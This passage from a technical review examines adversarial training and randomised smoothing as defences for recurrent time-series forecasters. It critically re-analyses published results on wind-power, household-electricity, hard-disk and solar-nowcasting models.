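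The procedures vary considerably across four studies of forecasters. The study by Anand and Pappas uses a state-space model, a different type of network from an LSTM.

| Study | Attacked examples | Clean examples | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues | Fresh at every update | None | 100 | ε = 0.15 |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, electricity data | Fixed set | Mixed in | 1 (FGSM) or about 6 to 29 (BIM) | Several values of ε |
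| *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* | Unclear | Mixed in | 1 (FGSM) or 5 (BIM, PGD) | ε tuned between 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Anand and Pappas | Fresh in every round | Before the attacked ones | Until a detector would raise an alarm | Set by the detector |

The third entry is unclear because the paper describes both a combined training set, which suggests fixed adversarial examples, and a min-max procedure, which suggests examples regenerated during training.

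Studies that mix clean and attacked examples minimise a weighted sum:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues set λ to 0.5 as a first guess and, because it worked well, did not try other values. Heinrich and colleagues in effect use λ = 1. Anand and Pappas train on clean data first and then fine-tune on attacked inputs with the correct targets, so the attack faces a competent forecaster from the start of fine-tuning.

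The training budget also has to match the attacks the forecaster will face. In theory, the inner maximum at ε = 0.2 covers every smaller attack too. But FGSM moves every input with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so a forecaster trained with it at 0.2 is never trained on a change of 0.05. Above the training budget, there is no protection even in theory. Mądry and colleagues found that their PGD-trained image models remained robust at or below the ε used in training, while the digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply a little above it. Training on a range of budgets helps with both problems. With fixed examples, each extra ε requires another copy of the data. A training loop that generates examples as it runs can draw a new ε for each batch without extra data or computation.

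### Layer-wise perturbation training

The methods so far change only the inputs, but layer-wise perturbation-based adversarial training (LPAT) also disturbs the signals inside the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed it for an LSTM that sorts hard drives into three groups by how soon they are likely to fail (*Layerwise Perturbation-Based Adversarial Training for Hard Drive Health Degree Prediction*, 2018).

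Each batch goes through the network twice. The first pass runs normally, and backpropagation gives $g_m$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of each layer m. In the second pass, every chosen layer adds a perturbation to its output before sending it on:

$$r_m=\varepsilon_m\,\frac{g_m}{\lVert g_m\rVert_2}$$

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss despite these perturbations. The formula limits the overall length of the perturbation and keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, whereas FGSM keeps only their signs. A second version measures how far the perturbation moves the network's output. It needs no correct answers, so it can also learn from unlabelled drives.

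Zhang and colleagues used LPAT to keep the network from overfitting to the few available examples of failed drives, not to defend against attackers. It raised accuracy from 82.1% to 90.2% on the larger of their two datasets, but all their tests used clean data.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* adapted LPAT as a defence and added two forms, fixed and random. The fixed form always uses a perturbation size in the middle of the expected attack range, which is 0.15 for the electricity data and 7 for the hard-disk data, on a scale of 0 to 255. The random form draws sizes from the whole range, 0.05 to 0.25 for electricity and 3 to 11 for hard disks. On the hard-disk data, both forms trained with FGSM did worse than the undefended model against FGSM at ε = 3.

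The adapted method may also differ from the original in a more basic way, because the paper describes the second pass as perturbing the gradients in each layer rather than the layers' outputs. Taken literally, this would change the weight updates without training the network on perturbed layer outputs, so it would not solve the min-max problem. It is unclear from the description whether the program works this way.

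Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the outputs are perturbed, networks whose internal values have no upper limit make those values very large, so that the perturbation becomes small by comparison. They concluded that for such networks it is usually better to perturb only the input. A standard LSTM cannot do this because its output stays between −1 and 1, but the LSTMs in the adapted version could, because they use ReLU, a function with no upper limit. The budget is also hard to interpret, because 0.15 on the scale of the electricity data has no fixed meaning in a hidden layer.

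### What each choice costs in computation

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. A k-step attack adds about k more of each, so an update takes about k + 1 times as long. If ordinary training takes five minutes, training with fresh FGSM examples takes about ten minutes, ten-step PGD takes 55 minutes, and the 100 steps used by Heinrich and colleagues take more than eight hours. LPAT needs one extra pass in each direction, so it takes about as long as FGSM. Longer look-back windows make every pass slower because a recurrent network has to process the time steps in order.

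Mixing in clean examples adds another pass if the batch keeps all its attacked windows, but nothing if clean windows replace half of them.

Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples takes much less computation than recomputing them at every update. With a ten-step attack and 50 rounds of training, recomputing takes 500 forward and 500 backward attack passes per window, while a fixed set takes ten of each. The formula in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* gives BIM 1,104 steps on the disk data at ε = 11, because each step is only 0.01 long. Recomputing those examples would be impractical, but using larger steps would be a safer way to reduce the computation than using a fixed set.

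In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) found that adversarially training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and 7,000 with PGD.

### Overfitting to the training attack

A network can learn to resist the attack used in its training and little else. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with FGSM at a large ε had no resistance to PGD. At a small ε, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same inputs as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train with. Of the forecasters described earlier, this seems to hold for the water-demand LSTM, but it does not hold for those of Mode and Hoque, which BIM damaged far more than FGSM did.

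The usual mechanism is gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original input no longer points towards the harmful changes. For instance, a forecaster might develop small, steep ripples in its response. FGSM follows the slope of a ripple and may raise one reading and lower the next, so that their effects on the forecast cancel. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, which gives it a better chance of finding the broader slope underneath.

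Later work on images showed how suddenly this can happen, and researchers now call it catastrophic overfitting. In one run of plain FGSM training described in Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data, though the network still resisted FGSM. A closer look at the collapse showed accuracy on clean images rising from 73% to 80%, so an engineer watching only the usual measures would have thought training was going well.

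Researchers give several explanations for the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign: shortly beforehand, a few of the training attacks lower the loss instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions in which FGSM moves the inputs. Pan found that gradually moving the weights from a robust state to a collapsed one changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the resistance to PGD. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. These accounts are compatible, since a training attack that covers only a few directions can easily miss a loss of robustness in the others.

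The remedies have improved since 2017. *SORA* (2026) sorts them into methods that add random noise, penalise suspicious behaviour, or adapt the size of the attack step. Starting FGSM from a random point is simple but unreliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it left an average accuracy of 43% under AutoAttack, a demanding set of varied attacks, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs. The best single-step methods reached about 50%, nearly the same as the best PGD training, in less than half the time. Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever resistance to PGD drops. It prevented collapse in every run, but it needs extra terms in the loss and fails with plain FGSM training.

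Starting from a trained network may also help. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained image model with FGSM stayed stable up to ε = 12 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, while a different network trained from scratch collapsed at ε = 8. Anand and Pappas also start from a trained model, but they fine-tune it with a multi-step attack.

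PGD training can fail when a network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that very small image networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. A forecaster that failed in this way would predict roughly the same value every time. Many published LSTM forecasters are small, so this is worth checking for.

None of these image studies shows how often FGSM training collapses in a recurrent forecaster. An engineer can check for collapse by running PGD on validation windows after each pass through the training data and watching for a growing gap between the PGD and FGSM errors. The PGD attack must be strong enough to expose the collapse. After the one Pan studied, the model still scored 86% accuracy against a three-step attack with small steps. Tests of forecasters often omit this check. For example, *On the Susceptibility and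 Robustness of Time Series Models* reports how each adversarially trained model performed against the attack it was trained on, which cannot detect this failure.

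## What adversarial training has achieved on recurrent forecasters

In reported experiments, adversarial training reduced recurrent forecasters' error under attack by between 2% and 95%, though in a few runs it brought no improvement or increased the error. The 2% figure is an average over ten wind farms, from the experiment with the most thorough attack. The 95% figure is for a hard-disk forecaster, and much of that reduction may be unrelated to robustness.

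### Ten wind farms

Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of ten Australian wind farms. They used hourly data from January 2012 to June 2013 for training and validation, and the next six months for testing. Each forecaster is an encoder-decoder LSTM with 32 units in each half. The decoder forecasts power one hour at a time, taking as input its own forecast for the previous hour and the predicted wind speed.

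They trained every model twice, once normally and once only on attacked windows, using fresh 100-step attacks at ε = 0.15 (about 0.5 metres per second of wind). They chose 100 steps after checking that 200 would not make the attack more successful. The other studies of recurrent forecasters discussed here do not report such a check. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of each farm's capacity.

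| Test data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.90 | 13.24 |
| Random noise, worst of 100 draws | 13.01 | 13.29 |
| Gradient-sign attack | 15.30 | 14.99 |

Adversarial training lowered the error under attack by 0.31 points but raised the error on clean inputs by 0.34. The gap between the two, which measures the damage from the attack, shrank from 2.40 points to 1.75, but about half of that reduction came from the higher clean error.

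The errors also vary between farms, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The gain of 0.31 could still be real, because both columns cover the same ten farms and some farms are harder to forecast than others. Farm-by-farm changes would show whether it is, but Heinrich and colleagues give only averages and standard deviations.

One likely reason for the small gain is that a wind-power forecaster has to respond to the wind forecast. If someone falsely raises the predicted wind speed by half a metre per second, a good model should predict more power. Training can't remove that response without making the model less accurate.

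The targeted attacks support this explanation. In one example, the attacker could not bring the power forecast close to the chosen pattern until ε reached 3.0, which is 20 times the normal budget and about 10 metres per second. The altered wind speeds also tended to follow the shape of the altered power forecast, with more wind where the attacker wanted more power. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that the LSTM behaves in a physically correct way even under attack.

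### Measuring robustness with a single score

RMSE can't tell us whether a targeted attacker obtained the forecast they wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore proposed three scores, each running from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the attacked error with the clean error:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{adv},y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y)}\right),\,1\right)$$

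Here $\hat{y}$ is the clean forecast, $\hat{y}_{adv}$ the attacked forecast and $y$ the truth. The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures how far the attack moved the forecast towards the attacker's target $y_{adv}$:

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y},y_{adv})}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat{y}_{adv},y_{adv})}\right),\,1\right)$$

(Both formulas also contain a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) An attack that doubles the error gives a PRS of 0.37, and an attack that halves the distance to the target gives a DRS of 0.37. For semi-targeted attacks, the DRS uses the distance from the attacker's permitted range. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

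$$\mathrm{TARS}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\mathrm{PRS}+\mathrm{DRS}}$$

A more general version has a weight β, which lets the user count the DRS for more or less than the PRS.

Heinrich and colleagues calculated the scores for each window and averaged them. Adversarial training raised the LSTM's PRS from 0.79 to 0.84 under untargeted attack. Its TARS rose from 0.78–0.84 to 0.82–0.88 under semi-targeted attacks, and from 0.86–0.90 to 0.90–0.93 under targeted ones. The training used only untargeted attacks, so the TARS gains show that some of the protection carried over to attackers with other goals.

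However, the PRS divides by the model's own clean error, so a model can improve its score by becoming less accurate on clean data. The formula gives 0.830 for ordinary training and 0.876 for adversarial training when applied to the average RMSEs in the table. If the clean error had stayed at 12.90% while the attacked error fell to 14.99%, the score would have been 0.850. By this rough calculation, more than half of the improvement comes from worse forecasts on clean data. A forecaster that ignored its inputs and always predicted the same output would score 1 on all three measures.

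### A more vulnerable forecaster gained more

Heinrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with a convolutional network that forecasts wind power for all of Germany. The network isn't recurrent, but it shows what the same training can do for a forecaster that is much easier to attack than the wind-farm LSTM. For each hour of its forecast, it reads five weather maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds, while the LSTM's decoder reads one new wind speed.

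With the same ε and 100 steps, the attack raised the convolutional network's RMSE from 5.24% of capacity to 46.18%. Adversarial training reduced the RMSE under attack to 7.77%. It also raised the TARS for targeted attacks from almost zero to at least 0.69, although individual forecasts remained easy to steer. RMSE on clean data rose to 6.22%, an increase of 19%, compared with 3% for the LSTM.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference in vulnerability. This fits the FGSM formula, in which many tiny effects add up. But real wind changes within the attack's budget would move a turbine's output by at most 10% of its rated power, while the convolutional network's error rose by about 41 points. The network must therefore also have been responding to patterns in the maps that would have no such effect on real turbines, which would explain part of the difference.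 Adversarial training can remove such responses with only a modest drawback, but the LSTM probably had few of them already.

These results don't show that recurrence protects a forecaster, because the two models differ in architecture, inputs and country, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The Swiss load LSTM that Chen and colleagues attacked was also recurrent, and it was very vulnerable. A forecaster like that would be a much better test of whether adversarial training can protect a recurrent network.

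### Household power and failing hard disks

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, a 2024 conference paper, reports far larger gains. Its abstract gives RMSE reductions of 72.41% for household electricity and 94.81% for hard disks.

The electricity forecaster is an LSTM with 100 units that predicts a household's average power for a day. It looks back only one day, because longer windows gave much larger errors, so its input sequence has a single step. Since an LSTM's memory normally starts at zero, the forget gate and the recurrent weights have no effect, and the network works like a non-recurrent one. The defence's results here are therefore little evidence of how it would perform on networks that carry information from step to step.

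The disk forecaster is a recurrent network, an encoder-decoder LSTM that reads five days of sensor data from one model of Seagate drive and estimates how many days remain before the drive fails.

The researchers attacked both forecasters with FGSM and BIM, using five budgets for each forecaster. These ranged from 5% to 25% of the data's range for electricity and from about 1% (ε = 3) to 4% (ε = 11) for disks. At the largest budgets, BIM raised the RMSE from 0.076 to 0.458 for electricity and from 0.072 to 0.361 for disks. FGSM did less damage at every budget. Changes of 0.05 to 0.2 raised the disk forecaster's error by less than 5%, so the researchers call it inherently robust to smaller budgets. But even 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the disk data's range, and almost any forecaster would withstand changes that small.

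The table shows how the paper's main defence, adding attacked copies to the training data, changed the RMSE. The undefended models' errors under attack are averages over the five budgets, calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Data and attack | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, FGSM | 0.0764 | 0.0761 | 0.2413 | 0.0847 |
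| Electricity, BIM | 0.0764 | 0.0802 | 0.2907 | 0.0949 |
| Disks, FGSM | 0.0715 | 0.0206 | 0.2132 | 0.0313 |
| Disks, BIM | 0.0715 | 0.0129 | 0.2487 | 0.0130 |

The two percentages in the abstract match the BIM rows exactly, but only if one compares the undefended model under attack with the defended model on clean data:

$$\frac{0.2907-0.0802}{0.2907}\approx72.41\%,\qquad\frac{0.2487-0.0129}{0.2487}\approx94.81\%$$

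This comparison credits the defence with the benefit of taking the attack away. Using the defended models' attacked errors instead, the reductions are

$$\frac{0.2907-0.0949}{0.2907}\approx67.4\%,\qquad\frac{0.2487-0.0130}{0.2487}\approx94.8\%$$

The correction is only five points for electricity and almost nothing for disks, because the attacks barely affected the defended models. Such a small effect is a reason to look closely at the attacks. The researchers don't make clear whether they recomputed the attacks after training the defended models. They also report a single attacked error for each defended model without making clear which budgets it covers. They tested each model only against the type of attack in its training data, so their tests can't detect overfitting to that attack.

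They conclude that training with BIM protects better than training with FGSM, even though BIM is the stronger attack. For electricity, this is true only of the percentage reduction in error, which is 67% with BIM and 65% with FGSM. The error under attack is higher with BIM, at 0.095 compared with 0.085 for FGSM.

The disk results are stranger, because training on BIM examples cut the error on clean data by 82%, from 0.0715 to 0.0129. There is no obvious reason why defending against attacks would do this, but additional training might. If the researchers added one attacked copy for each of the five budgets, the defended model was trained on six times as many examples in every pass through the data. Training another model on six unaltered copies would have tested this explanation. The undefended model also looks unstable. Its validation error was 0.849, about twelve times its test error, and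 different cross-validation settings gave test errors from 0.07 to 0.31.

The task may also have been too easy. The five-day dataset holds only the last five days of each drive's life. If every window covers one drive's last five days, the correct answer is always the same countdown from five to one, and a network can learn to produce it without using the sensor data. Such a network would be almost perfectly accurate and almost immune to attack. If the errors are in days, an RMSE of 0.013 is an error of about 20 minutes in the predicted time of failure, which would be very surprising for a real forecaster working from daily readings.

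### Layer-wise training in the same experiment

The researchers also tested the fixed and random forms of layer-wise perturbation training (LPAT). Each form gives a single test RMSE for each attack:

| Data and attack | Undefended, mean over budgets | Fixed LPAT | Random LPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, FGSM | 0.2413 | 0.0974 | 0.0979 |
| Electricity, BIM | 0.2907 | 0.0985 | 0.1010 |
| Disks, FGSM | 0.2132 | 0.1422 | 0.1457 |
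| Disks, BIM | 0.2487 | 0.0926 | 0.0455 |

LPAT did worse than adding attacked copies in all eight comparisons. On the disks, its errors against FGSM at ε = 3 were 0.142 and 0.146, compared with 0.124 for the undefended model. The researchers suggest this happened because training with an average perturbation size of 7 did not prepare the model for such a small attack.

A simpler possibility is that the 0.142 in the table of LPAT results is an average over all five budgets. It would then naturally exceed the undefended error at the smallest budget, and the fair comparison would be with the undefended average of 0.213. But the table doesn't specify whether its errors are for clean data, one budget or all five. If 0.142 is the error on clean data, the defence doubled the clean error, which is worse than the researchers' own reading. On the disk data, random LPAT had half the error of the fixed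 form with BIM but did slightly worse with FGSM. The researchers attribute this kind of variation to the sizes that happen to come up during training. Repeated runs would show how much of it is chance.

### Old attacks on new models

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* is the broadest study here. It compares seven architectures: an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU, a simple recurrent network, a convolutional network and two hybrids of convolution and LSTM. Each model uses 23 past values to predict the next value of temperature, power consumption, humidity, wind speed or hurricane intensity. The researchers trained every model three more times, once with FGSM examples, once with BIM examples and once with PGD examples. The three basic recurrent networks had the following RMSE on power consumption:

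| | LSTM | GRU | Simple recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FGSM, before → after defence | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.27 → 0.07 |
| BIM, before → after defence | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| PGD, before → after defence | 0.18 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.22 → 0.08 |

These are the best results among the five datasets. For humidity, the defence against BIM reduced the LSTM's error only from 0.13 to 0.11. For hurricanes, the LSTM's error under PGD rose slightly with the defence, from 0.28 to 0.30, while the GRU's fell from 0.36 to 0.26.

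The experimenters tested the defended models on the original attacked data, which they had computed against the undefended models, and never on attacks computed against the defended models. The defended models may simply have learned to cancel the old perturbations, like the forecaster in the earlier example of a fixed training set.

Retraining a model, even without any defence, may weaken an attack made for the earlier version. When Mode and Hoque used BIM inputs made for one recurrent network on another, the inputs lost two-fifths to half of their effect. Some of the improvement in the table could come from this. To measure how much, the experimenters could have retrained each model on clean data from a different random start and tested it on the same attacked inputs. They also don't report the defended models' errors on clean data, so it is unknown how much accuracy the defence loses there.

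On power consumption data, FGSM raised the LSTM's error to 0.26, PGD to 0.18 and BIM to only 0.09. With equal budgets, BIM should usually raise error at least as much as FGSM. The experimenters suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too.

A more likely explanation is that the separately tuned budgets differed. If damage grows roughly in proportion to the budget, FGSM at 0.3 would do about three times as much harm as BIM at 0.1, which is close to what they measured. Their conclusion that PGD is the hardest attack to recover from may also result from this tuning. They also conclude that LSTMs and GRUs recover slightly better than other networks, but on power consumption the convolutional network ended with lower errors than both under all three attacks.

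Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *FEMUS-Nowcast*, report something rarer, a defence with no cost in clean accuracy. Their model estimates the current output of a solar installation from a photograph of the sky. It consists of four blocks of convolution and pooling followed by an output layer, with no recurrent part, so it can only be indirect evidence about LSTMs. They trained it on a mixture of 80% clean images and 20% images attacked with FGSM or PGD, then attacked 30% of the test images. With FGSM at the largest budget, the RMSE in kilowatts was:

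| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny days, clean | 0.411 | 0.389 |
| Sunny days, attacked | 3.278 | 0.434 |
| Cloudy days, clean | 3.044 | 3.047 |
| Cloudy days, attacked | 7.623 | 2.863 |

Adversarial training made the model very slightly less accurate on clean data. RMSE rose by 0.003 kilowatts on cloudy days, and MAE rose by 0.006 on sunny days. On cloudy days, the defended model was more accurate on the attacked data than on clean data, which is puzzling because an attack designed to increase this model's error shouldn't normally reduce it.

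The paper's pseudocode suggests why. It creates one set of attacked test images and uses it for all the models, including the defended one, so the attack was probably not aimed at the defended model. The pseudocode also builds the attacked training images from the test set. Tusher and colleagues call these images training data in the text, so this may be a slip in notation. But if the pseudocode is accurate, the defended model was trained on the test images with the correct answers, and we can't infer from its results how it would perform on new images.

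The defended model was also tested against BIM and a momentum attack, neither of which had been used in training. BIM did more harm than FGSM, raising the RMSE to 0.543 on sunny days and 3.248 on cloudy days. These errors are still far below those of the undefended model under FGSM.

### When the surge is real

In all the experiments described so far, the attacker falsifies data. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (2025), consider an attacker who takes control of water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers and switches them on together to destabilise the grid. The meters then accurately record demand that the attacker has created.

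The forecaster here is part of an alarm system. It predicts a household's power use for the next minute from the past 60 minutes of use, and the system raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. If the forecaster adapts quickly to a surge, it soon predicts the surge and the readings no longer trigger the alarm. It should instead keep predicting what the household would have used without the attack.

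Madabhushi and Dewri changed the usual training in several ways. They altered only the last of the 60 readings, by between 4 and 13 kilowatts, and did this to just 5% of the training examples. They also reversed the sign in the attack formula, so that the change follows the direction that should reduce the loss:

$$x'_{t-1}=x_{t-1}-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)$$

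The step is so large that it overshoots, so the altered example makes forecasting harder. A much smaller step in the same direction would make it easier and teach the model little. Suppose the model predicts 1.0 kilowatt, the truth is 1.1, and each extra kilowatt in the last reading adds 0.8 to the forecast. Raising the reading by 0.125 would make the forecast perfect, but raising it by 8 sends the forecast to 7.4. The model then learns to predict 1.1 despite the spike, which is what the alarm needs. When the forecast is too high, the formula lowers the last reading instead, and the program replaces any negative result with zero.

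The table shows the LSTM's results. The RMSE is for attacked data, apparently measured against the household's normal use. The detection and false-alarm rates are averages over 2,000 simulated attacks, which added between 1 and 100 kilowatts to between 5% and 100% of the readings.

| Training | RMSE (kW) | Surges detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.03 | 51% | 44% |
| FGSM | 1.21 | 95% | 12% |
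| BIM | 0.87 | 45% | 19% |
| PGD | 0.96 | 56% | 39% |

All three methods made the forecasts much more stable, but only FGSM made the alarm reliable. BIM gave the lowest forecast error and the worst detection rate, so a lower error under attack doesn't guarantee a better alarm. The LSTM trained with FGSM on one household's data also detected about 95% of surges in each of two other datasets, from households in Mexico and Norway. When the extra demand rose gradually, it detected between 84% and 88% of surges across the three datasets.

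Madabhushi and Dewri also trained the LSTM with random changes of 4 to 13 kilowatts to the last reading, without computing gradients. This improved detection, though by less than FGSM did, so the gradient may not have been essential. The model still missed surges of 100 kilowatts when they affected about 80% of the readings. Architecture also mattered, since a hybrid of convolution and LSTM had an RMSE of 0.33 without adversarial training, well below that of every defended LSTM. Adversarial training barely changed the hybrid's RMSE.

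These results don't show how the LSTM would perform against FGSM, BIM or PGD at forecast time, because Madabhushi and Dewri used those methods only to create training examples. Their test surges came from an attacker with no knowledge of the model. They also found that the models tended to underpredict after adversarial training. This widens the gap that reveals an attack, but it can also cause a false alarm when a customer turns on a large appliance.

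## Averaging over random noise and switching between models

Adversarial training produces one fixed set of weights, and an attacker who obtains them can search for a new weakness. Two other defences add randomness at forecast time. Randomised smoothing runs the forecaster on many noisy copies of the input and averages the results. A moving-target defence keeps a pool of slightly different models and chooses among them at random.

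### How randomised smoothing works

Let f be a trained forecaster, and let e hold one random number for each input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed forecaster is

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+e)\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Neural networks are too complicated for an exact calculation of this average, so engineers estimate it from N noisy copies:

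$$g_N(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x+e_i)$$

Smoothing does not protect a linear forecaster, because the noise cancels out. The one-unit forecaster described earlier shifts by 0.089 under attack with or without it. Smoothing helps when the forecaster's response is jagged. If the response to one reading contains a ripple, sin(kx), averaging multiplies the ripple by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With σ = 0.1 on data scaled from 0 to 1, a ripple that repeats every 0.2 units shrinks to less than 1% of its height, while one that repeats every 1.0 units retains 82% of its height.

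The same averaging blurs sharp responses that are correct. If a pump starts when a tank falls below a certain level, the smoothed forecast changes gradually around that level. More noise removes more of the ripples an attacker could exploit, but also more of this useful detail. The noise can also widen the prediction intervals of a forecaster that gives a range of outcomes, because each outcome may come from a different noisy input.

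### What the average can guarantee

Smoothing comes with a mathematical limit on how far an attack can move the forecast. The limit uses the L2 norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared input changes. If all the forecasts of f lie within a range of width B, then

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le\frac{B}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\approx\frac{0.4\,B}{\sigma}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

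Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, use a lemma about smoothed functions from earlier work to limit how far an attack can move the forecast. The limit holds for any architecture, including an LSTM. It doesn't ensure accuracy, so a forecast that was wrong before the attack may stay wrong.

Gradient-sign attacks limit the change to each value, and changing n values by ε each gives a total change with an L2 norm of ε√n. For the 98 inputs in Mode and Hoque's electricity model, that is 9.9ε. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula limits the shift to 39% of the forecast's range. At ε = 0.05 the limit is almost twice the range, so it guarantees nothing. Other kinds of noise are unlikely to solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of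 noise distributions, the largest per-value budget that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A tighter limit is possible if one measures how the forecaster behaves under noise. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use V, the variance of the forecasts across the noisy copies. The smoothed forecast cannot move by more than s if the L2 norm of the attack is below

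$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{V}\right)}$$

Their stronger version also uses G, the gradient of the smoothed forecast. For an attack with L2 norm R, the largest possible shift is

$$\sqrt{V-\sigma^2\lVert G\rVert_2^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+R\,\lVert G\rVert_2$$

For the one-unit forecaster, the gradient formula gives a much tighter limit than the variance formula. Changing each of the ten inputs by 0.1 gives R = 0.316. With σ = 0.1, the variance formula limits the shift to 4.9, while the gradient formula limits it to 0.105, close to the true worst case of 0.089. The gradient formula's first term is zero here because the forecaster is linear. For an LSTM it wouldn't be zero, and it grows extremely fast once R exceeds σ. V and G also have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting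 the rotation angle of handwritten digits, not on forecasting.

For forecasters that output a probability distribution, Yoon and colleagues proved that smoothing keeps the average shift in the distribution's quantiles below a constant times $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The proof covers recurrent forecasters if their predicted means and variances are bounded. They did not report the constant's value for any trained model, so an engineer can't use the result alone to work out how far a particular forecast could move.

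Some guarantees need no random noise. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) calculates an upper bound on how much a simple recurrent network predicting tank levels could amplify an L2 change in its inputs and starting state. The bound was about 1% above the largest amplification found by testing on short sequences, and about 30% above it on longer ones. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) works directly with a limit on the input change at each time step. Its method encloses each activation function between straight lines, but the approximation errors feed back through the network and accumulate. It was tested only on simple recurrent classifiers.

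None of this work certifies an LSTM or GRU forecaster at the per-value budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 common in attack studies.

### Smoothing a recurrent forecaster

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster that predicts by drawing many possible future paths. They also tried noise training, which adds random noise to the training data without computing any attack. Their attack uses the full gradient rather than only its sign, and limits the L2 norm of the percentage changes. At the budget of 0.6 shown here, an attacker could change each of the 96 hourly traffic readings by about 6%.

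The table gives the next-step forecast error before and after attack, calculated as the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values. The standard deviation of the smoothing noise is 10% of each reading for electricity and 50% for the other datasets.

| Data | Ordinary | Smoothed | Noise-trained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.008 → 0.178 | 0.015 → 0.154 | 0.013 → 0.064 | 0.014 → 0.063 |
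| M4-Daily (mixed daily series) | 0.018 → 0.254 | 0.026 → 0.226 | 0.027 → 0.119 | 0.028 → 0.124 |
| Road traffic | 0.146 → 0.467 | 0.196 → 0.412 | 0.149 → 0.359 | 0.186 → 0.356 |
| Electricity | 0.071 → 0.472 | 0.066 → 0.474 | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.065 → 0.241 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack by 11% to 13% on three datasets but did not reduce it on electricity. It also raised the error on clean traffic data by a third. Noise training reduced the error under attack by 23% to 64%, and adding smoothing to it made almost no difference at this budget. Smoothing was more useful against the largest attacks. For the last step of the M4-Daily forecast at a budget of 1.4, noise training alone raised the error from 0.442 to 0.493, while smoothing alone reduced it to 0.392.

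A second form of smoothing is meant to defend against a live attacker who can change only the newest reading. It adds noise to that reading and to the forecaster's own earlier predictions, but not to older readings. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the newest M4-Daily reading, the later forecasts moved by 27% without the defence, 19% with this smoothing and 10% with noise training alone. When the new reading was unaltered, however, the smoothing increased the movement from 0.7% to 3.7%.

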